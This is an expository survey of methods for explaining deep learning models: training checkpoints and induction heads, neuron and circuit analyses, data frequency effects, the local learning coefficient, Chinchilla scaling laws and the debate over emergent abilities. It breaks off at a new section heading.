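# Four ways to explain what a deep learning model does: training and scale, internal representations, neurons, and data

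## What does it mean to explain a model's behaviour, and why are there four kinds of answer?

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. People write the training procedure but not the rules by which the finished model translates a sentence or recognises a dog, and usually nobody knows what those rules are. Explaining a model's behaviour means finding out what produced it. Researchers look for the cause in four places: the course and scale of the training, the representations inside the model, its individual neurons, and the data used to train and test it.

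"Behaviour" here means a regularity in what a model outputs over some set of inputs. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a model as a function $M: X \times R \to Y$ from an input and some randomness to an output. A behaviour is a simpler function $B: X \to F$ from the same input to one feature of the output, such as whether a generated text will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much a behaviour explains by how many bits knowing $B(x)$ removes from the uncertainty about the output. An exact copy of a deterministic model would score perfectly on that measure but explain nothing, so they also want a behaviour to have a short description.

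Suppose someone asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but the model keeps naming another band. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this question in studying why language models get facts wrong. Why does the model make this mistake?

### From training data to a test score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model's predictions miss the real text. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Engineers save copies of the weights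 during training, called checkpoints.

The model processes its input in layers. The numbers that it computes on the way are activations: the weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer adds two things. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

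$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The MLP itself is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron, and the matching column of $W_2$ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it is active. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this makes the stream a sum of contributions from individual components. A researcher can delete one term of the sum and see what happens to the output.

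All this forms a causal chain:

training data and objective → training run → weights → activations (given an input) → output → score (given a benchmark)

Training and scaling methods examine the training run. Methods for representations examine activations as patterns across many units, and methods for neurons examine them one unit at a time. Data methods cover both the training data and the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers, because the test questions are data too.

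| Family | Question | What researchers need | What they get | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and scaling | When did the behaviour appear, and does it depend on size? | Checkpoints, or models of several sizes | A curve over training steps or model size | Train again with a different length, size or random seed |
| Internal representations | What information do the activations carry, and does the model use it? | Weights and activations | A pattern or direction that stands for a concept | Remove, add or replace the pattern |
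| Neurons | Which units drive the output? | Activations of single units | A short list of units and what activates them | Switch the units off or force them on |
| Data and benchmark distribution | Which examples produced the behaviour, and how far does the score depend on the test? | The training corpus and the test set | Counts or rankings of examples | Train again without the examples, or change the test |

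The division into four kinds is a convenience, and others divide the field differently. Barez and colleagues, for example, sort methods by the kind of evidence they give. The division does match a distinction that Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw in *Position* between two "why" questions. The first is why a model gave this output on this input, which is a question about activations. The second is why the model developed the behaviour at all, which is a question about the training run and the data. They consider the first question scientifically limited because its answer may hold for only one set of weights. That limitation matters less to someone who has to repair or monitor one particular model.

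### Four answers to one error

The training answer is that the model never learned the Boardwalk fact, learned it late, or learned it and then lost it, and checkpoints can show which happened. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained twelve small language models on English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and other entities came up at each training step. It tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that the model gained some facts and lost others throughout, with the largest gains in the last part of training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy on English facts by step 50,000 of 400,000 and then hardly improved. The two studies used different tests, and learning may have gone on for longer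 in *LMEnt* because its test consists mostly of obscure facts. Model size also matters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model, with one billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can supply the missing answer when it sees the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before that answer. They count it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it. Two of these run in reverse, like the Boardwalk question, which gives the club and asks for the band. Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it encoded. Part of that gap arises because passing four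 questions is harder than completing one passage. But under the same definitions, direct recall was 84.6% for facts from the most-visited pages. The test uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show where a fact sits in the model or what form it takes. Researchers have to examine the activations to find that out.

The neuron answer is that a particular neuron pushes the model toward the wrong word. In an example from *Darkness Visible (2026)*, the prompt was "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". The residual stream already favoured "moon" before a certain MLP acted, and a core group of neurons then moved the prediction toward "the". Disabling neurons in this mechanism raised the model's recall of facts by 8 percentage points. Removing the whole mechanism made the model slightly worse at predicting text overall, because the neurons help in the common case, where the next word is a function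 word, but hurt recall of rare facts.

Finally, the fact may rarely appear in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with ten thousand.

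These answers can all be correct, because they concern different links of the chain. If few documents mention Oasis and the Boardwalk together, training gives the model few chances to connect them. The connection may form late and stay weak, strong enough to complete the Wikipedia passage but too weak to answer a bare question, and a few neurons can easily override a weak signal in the residual stream. This account of the Boardwalk question is a reconstruction, and the evidence for its parts comes from different models, but some links have direct support. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models (2025)* reports that the more often a subject and object occur together in the data, the more clearly the model represents their relation in a simple linear form, and that this holds at every phase of training. Frequency does not fully determine which facts a model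 learns and keeps, though. The Wikipedia-trained model of Gottesman and colleagues forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training, and it learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

### Describing, predicting and changing

Claims about causes vary in strength. The weakest only describe a pattern. For example, Kandpal and colleagues found that the models they examined were more accurate on questions with more relevant documents. Questions about rare facts might just be harder, but this is less likely because people who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Even so, the finding is still a correlation.

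A prediction states a result before it is known. Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely forecast what a model will do before training it. The main exception they give is the scaling law, a formula that forecasts a model's loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. A rule can fit known results well without predicting new ones. Liu and colleagues, for example, built a rule that guesses from frequency alone whether OLMo will get a fact right. For English, it guesses "right" when at least 108 documents mention both halves of the fact, and it is correct 82% of the time. But they chose the threshold using the same facts they scored it on, and always guessing "right" would do nearly as well, because OLMo answers about 80% of the English questions correctly. Researchers can also predict behaviour from a model's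 internals. *H-Neurons (2025)* reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer will be a hallucination, a confident falsehood. Those neurons would be useful for flagging hallucinations even if they did not cause them.

Interventions give the strongest evidence because the researcher changes the supposed cause and leaves as much else as possible alone. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of quiz questions, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the original model already mostly got wrong. The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, so the shorter run may explain a small part of the drop.

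An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models (2026)* describes six neurons that together support predictions involving the article "an". Removing all six changes the predictions substantially, but removing any one has almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them contributes.

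### Why the same outputs can hide different mechanisms

A test score cannot distinguish a fact that the model never stored from one that it stored and failed to recall, since both count as one wrong answer. Right answers have the same problem. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to output the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Many of the networks arrange the numbers around a circle. Some then add the angles of the two inputs $a$ and $b$, as one does when reading a clock. Others average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and work out which slice of the "pizza" it falls in. For each candidate answer $c$, the two methods compute the scores

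$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not contain $c$, so unless it is zero, both formulas give the highest score to the same answer. Anyone who marks only the answers will see no difference. Zhong and colleagues found it in the size of the scores, which in Pizza networks depends on $a-b$.

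Even a system's full output can fail to show how it works. *The price of knowing how a network computes (2026)* describes two systems, one with feedback among its four noisy units and one without, that respond to every input with exactly the same probabilities at a given delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct system after about 17 trials. Internal recordings can also be inconclusive, because quite different mechanisms can produce identical recordings if one unit goes unrecorded.

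A difference between models that doesn't show in their outputs starts to matter when the inputs change or when someone trains the models further. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses were all within a 5% band. They then trained each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines drawn between cities. In each training example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. On new examples of that kind, the median model scored 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and the models that failed had often done as well as the others on the unmixed examples.

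To find the cause, Yang and Park took one of the best models and trained two poor ones to match its internal activations. After learning the angle task, the two scored 0.28 and 0.27 on the mixed examples, well above their earlier scores but below the best models' 0.40 or more. When Yang and Park instead trained the poor models to match the good model's outputs, their predictions became more like the good model's, but their scores on the mixed examples stayed at about 0.07.

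## When in training does a behaviour appear?

Yang and Park's transformers finished their first round of training with nearly equal losses but different internals, so they must have diverged at some point during those runs. Researchers can't tell when from the finished models, so they study checkpoints saved during training.

### How to read a training run

The work has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints often enough to catch fast changes. Pythia, a family of open models, has 154 for each model: one before training starts, then one at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.
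2. Run the same tests on every checkpoint, and take the same internal measurements, such as a score for how strongly each attention head copies earlier text.
3. Split the loss by type of example, because an average over millions of tokens can hide a large change in a few of them.
4. Find the moment of change. For a measure $f$ that rises as the behaviour appears, one simple rule picks the step $t$ at which $[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$ is largest. This is where the rise speeds up most, over a chosen interval $\Delta$.
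5. Change something in the training and see whether the behaviour comes earlier, later or not at all.

Barez and colleagues describe a basic design for the fifth and last step, the forked run. The researcher starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint, varies a single factor, and compares the resulting models. This is the only step that tests a cause, since the first four show only when the behaviour appeared and what else changed around that time. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that degrading the training data early in a run causes permanent deficits, but degrading it later does not.

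### Induction heads

The best-studied case is in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) traces much of this ability to a pair of attention heads.

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, as in "A B ... A". The first head of the pair, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token, so the residual stream at B includes the information that A came just before. At the second A, the other head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the pair does not rely on memorised word sequences. The mechanism needs two layers because a single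 head compares only the contents of two positions, and those contents include the preceding token only if an earlier head has copied it there.

Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's predicted probability. They measure in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Before a model had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, its loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) lower than on the 50th. After about 5 billion tokens, the difference was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position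 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is 1–2% of the way through training. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Splitting the loss by token gave a more specific check. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction would cause this new error, unlike a general improvement in prediction.

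Even so, two things that happen together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues note that they had data from only 15 points in time for the large models, and that the underlying change might be that the model learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. Except in the experiments that varied the dataset, all their models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the change happening at the same point in each model is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

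They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a vector from the current token with a vector, the key, from each earlier token. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ could mix the key of token $j$ with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where training sets $\alpha^h$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This does the first head's job in advance, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

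Removing heads from trained models gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they consider the same test only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had no such tests for their largest models, where removing every head in turn at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that passes the random-token test and also helps translate between English, French and German. A few such examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they aren't enough to establish how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

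Later experiments partly explain how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer simplified until 19 quantities captured its training. Three of them grew large, and together they make up an induction head. Removing the other 16 did not delay its formation. In the small transformers of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss also dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. But many of the heads developed gradually, as Barez and colleagues note, and the sudden drop came from their combined effect, so a sharp change in behaviour does not imply a sharp change in any one component.

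*What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives a mixed result for language models. Its models first trained on one kind of sequence, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training on text. Models that had first seen English formed induction heads sooner than models starting from scratch, and their advantage in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) peaked at about 30% while only they had such heads. The advantage shrank between about 15 and 30 million words, as the other models caught up. Models first trained on an artificial language of brackets also had an advantage, of about 15%, but it peaked before any model had induction heads, so an early advantage can have sources other than these heads.

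### The mechanism can outlast its parts

Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score stays flat after the change, which might suggest that the mechanism behind it stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of assumption in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. A circuit here is a small set of components that preserves at least 80% of a model's performance on a task when the researcher corrupts everything else.

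One of the four tasks Tigges and colleagues studied was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task has three stages. First, induction heads detect the repeated name, along with duplicate-detecting heads in most of the models. A second group of heads passes this information to the third stage, where "name-mover" heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence and further heads lower the probability of the repeated one. For each stage, they measured the effect of the expected heads as a share of the effect of all the heads that could have influenced it. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, and they held steady once the circuit had formed.

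Individual heads changed roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. An explanation that named this head would have been wrong for the last nine-tenths of training, though the account of the three stages would have remained right. Late in training, another head stopped continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" just as a head six layers further up began doing so.

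*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a similar turnover in models of about a billion parameters, and checks it by removing heads. In Pythia, the heads that had stopped looking like induction heads no longer affected copying by the end of training. In OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, some of these heads still affected copying even though they had lost the recognisable pattern. Removing the group lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points when the circuit formed and by 4.0 at the end of training.

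Where induction heads form also depends partly on chance. *What Survives the Reset* compared models trained from scratch with three random seeds and found induction heads in 12 different places, none of them common to all three seeds.

Tigges and colleagues used tasks simple enough for small models, and all their models come from one family, so harder tasks may not show the same stability. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which the mechanism itself changes. Some induction heads turn into heads that carry a summary of the task, and these come to account for most of the model's performance when a prompt contains a few worked examples. In some artificial settings, a model first learns from the context and later uses answers stored in its weights instead.

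The order in which models learn to predict words seems to vary much less. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, which don't use standard attention. For tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, they compared the probability a model gave each word with the word's $n$-gram probability, which is estimated from how often the word follows the previous $n-1$ words in the training data. Early in training, the models' predictions matched word frequency best. The match with two-word sequences peaked next, then with three-word sequences, and so on up to five, while the match with shorter sequences declined. Word frequency, $n$-gram probability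 and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained to compare architectures had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another from step 80 onwards. But those runs lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, just short of the point where Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning begin to improve sharply. The comparison therefore covers the stage in which models learn local word statistics, and does not show whether later stages are as uniform.

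### Changes that the loss curve hides

In-context learning affects so many tokens that its appearance causes a bump in the overall loss curve. Most abilities affect too few tokens to do this. If many of them appear suddenly but at different times, the overall loss still falls smoothly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways to find such changes. They follow each token separately, and they divide each change in its loss among different directions of movement in the space of weights. From one checkpoint to the next, the loss on example $x$ changes by approximately

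$$L_{\text{new}}(x)-L_{\text{old}}(x)\approx\sum_b g_b(x)\,m_b,$$

where $b$ runs over a set of perpendicular directions. The slope $g_b(x)$ measures how sensitive the example's loss is to movement along $b$, and $m_b$ is how far training moved the weights that way. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints and drops those along which the average loss does not fall. It then groups tokens whose losses change at the same time along the same direction.

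Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew in advance that one skill to look for was carrying a 1 from the previous digit. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves missed this skill, since only 51% of the tokens in the group richest in carries involved one. In POLCA's richest group, 97% did. This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms groups separately for each direction and so has more chances to produce one good group. Stronger evidence comes from timing, since about 36% of POLCA's groups changed abruptly after the average loss had flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

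They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where nobody had listed the skills beforehand. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by hand, and they did not alter training to test whether a group stood for one skill. The method also takes a lot of computation. In the addition experiment they measured every token every 20 steps, which may not be feasible for large models.

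Gaps between checkpoints make it hard to tell how sudden a change was. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a jump in how internal states evolve from layer to layer in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, somewhere between steps 256 and 512. Pythia has no checkpoint between those two, so the change could have taken only a few steps or as long as all the training before it. It happened after roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens, while Tigges and colleagues date most Pythia models' induction heads to just after 2 billion, so the two are probably separate events.

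### The local learning coefficient

The induction-head score works only for researchers who already know what an induction head is. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many settings of the parameters give the same function, offers a measure that does not require choosing a behaviour first. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

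$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less, and when $m=1$ the logarithm drops out.

For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is 1 and halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the coefficient is $1/4$, and halving $\epsilon$ removes only 16% of the area, because there are many ways to move the weights with almost no effect on the loss. The coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be specified to keep the loss low, since each halving of the permitted error requires $\lambda$ more bits. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in this sense. In a standard statistical model with $d$ parameters, the coefficient is always $d/2$, but in a neural network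 it depends on which solution training finds.

Nobody can compute such a volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by shaking the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\,\big],\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over random weights near $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\}$, where $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to $w^*$. In practice, the samples come from a noisy form of gradient descent.

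Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages, and only then compared the stages with what the model was doing. In the first stage, the model learned which word tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer sequences. Heads that copy the previous token formed in the third stage. Induction heads formed in the fourth, along with a jump in in-context learning. The coefficient thus separated the two halves of the induction mechanism without any information about attention heads. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

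The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator anyway and found it stable as long as $\gamma$ kept the samples close. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to events only after training was over, and have not yet used it to predict a transition.

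### Is it enough to explain the finished model?

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour at all. They compare current practice to film-makers leaving mistakes to be fixed in post-production. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts like "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without showing them the change. The pictures became more varied, but the model stayed as biased as before. Knowing how the finished model links "CEO" to white men would help the company patch it, but the company still wouldn't know how to train the next model differently.

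Knowing how a structure formed during training can also change how researchers interpret it. Some image networks contain neurons that respond to a single class of picture, and these once seemed a natural place to start interpreting a network. Biderman and colleagues recount that such neurons turned out to harm performance, and that later work explained them as remnants of early training. Experiments on the finished network can reveal the harm, but researchers need to study training to explain why the neurons are there.

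They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, steering a run that is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. They accept that fixes after training are often necessary in the short term, but object that failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) keep coming back.

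One practical objection is that the evidence is rarely available. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run can be recorded, but only those who run the training or receive the recordings can use them. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because no other model family offered checkpoints across so many sizes and training set-ups. Researchers who have neither recordings nor checkpoints may be able to explain only the finished model.

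The other objection is that knowing when a behaviour appears does not explain why it appears. Induction heads form after a few billion tokens, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still treats it as an open question which properties of natural language cause them. The timing also does not identify the training data responsible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the most influential training examples are spread evenly over the run, although the heads appear abruptly.

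This objection is right about the first four steps of the procedure, but experiments that alter training can address it. The smeared-key models are one example. Barez et al. and Biderman et al. both cite another, by Angelica Chen et al., on models that learn by filling in masked words. In those models, attention heads abruptly began to track the grammatical structure of sentences, shortly before scores on a grammar test rose. When the researchers suppressed this tracking during training, the rise in grammar scores came later too.

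## What does the size of a model explain?

Research on scale compares the final models from many training runs, rather than checkpoints from one run, to find out how the result depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. Its best-established finding is that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as these increase, which researchers can fit to small models and extend to larger ones.

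### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training data is finite. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

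The published constants are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69+0.084+0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues built this model and called it Chinchilla. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests, so the law had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained for longer would do better. In 2020, Kaplan et al. had advised using a tenfold increase in computing budget to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size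 and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan et al. using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

The constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure, refitted the formula and got $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $a=0.3478$ and $b=0.3658$. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, close to the old figure, but the data term falls from 0.163 to 0.075. So a formula can predict the total loss well and still be wrong about how much of it comes from a shortage of data.

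The original constants imply that the best use of a training budget is about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually used. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the figure of 20 holds up even though the published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from a standard calculation. This ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

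Recent work also changes the formula. Because the Chinchilla law adds its terms, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that larger models generally gain more from extra data. They add one exponent, $k$, to link the two terms:

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}+E.$$

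On their own grid of runs, this reduced the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%. On the other grid it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, but the improvement was clearer for less distant predictions. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that a linked form predicts the loss of a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model better than the additive one.

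All these laws describe an average over every token, so they don't show which skills a larger model gains. Two models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably on particular tasks, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as models grow, some task scores rise steadily, others level off and a few get worse. The laws also don't identify a mechanism. For example, the formula doesn't explain why Hoffmann and colleagues measured exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 when results for simpler learning problems had suggested about one half.

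### Do some abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. In one of their examples, a test of simple arithmetic that includes three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion, so the threshold doesn't depend on the task alone.

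Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters, without such a change in design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average score is $p^{10}$ if only perfect answers earn credit, and $10(1-p)$ if the score is the number of wrong tokens.

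| Chance that each token is right | Share of answers with all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As $p$ rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.11 to 0.90. At $p=0.50$, the model would usually score zero on a hundred-question test, although it gets half the tokens right. A smooth improvement could therefore look like a sudden new ability. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, real token errors are not independent.

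"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even with exact-match scoring, a larger set of test questions showed that the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. That share is weak evidence by itself, since a rule used in many tests will tend to appear in many of the claimed cases. Re-scoring the same outputs is a better check. The paper did this for LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks, using a score that takes the model's probabilities into account, and the jumps disappeared.

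Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that scored near chance, but they pointed out that this doesn't show at what scale the score will rise. The difference between loss and score also matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du et al., who found that emergent abilities occur when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not eliminate this tipping point.

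### The same size can give different results

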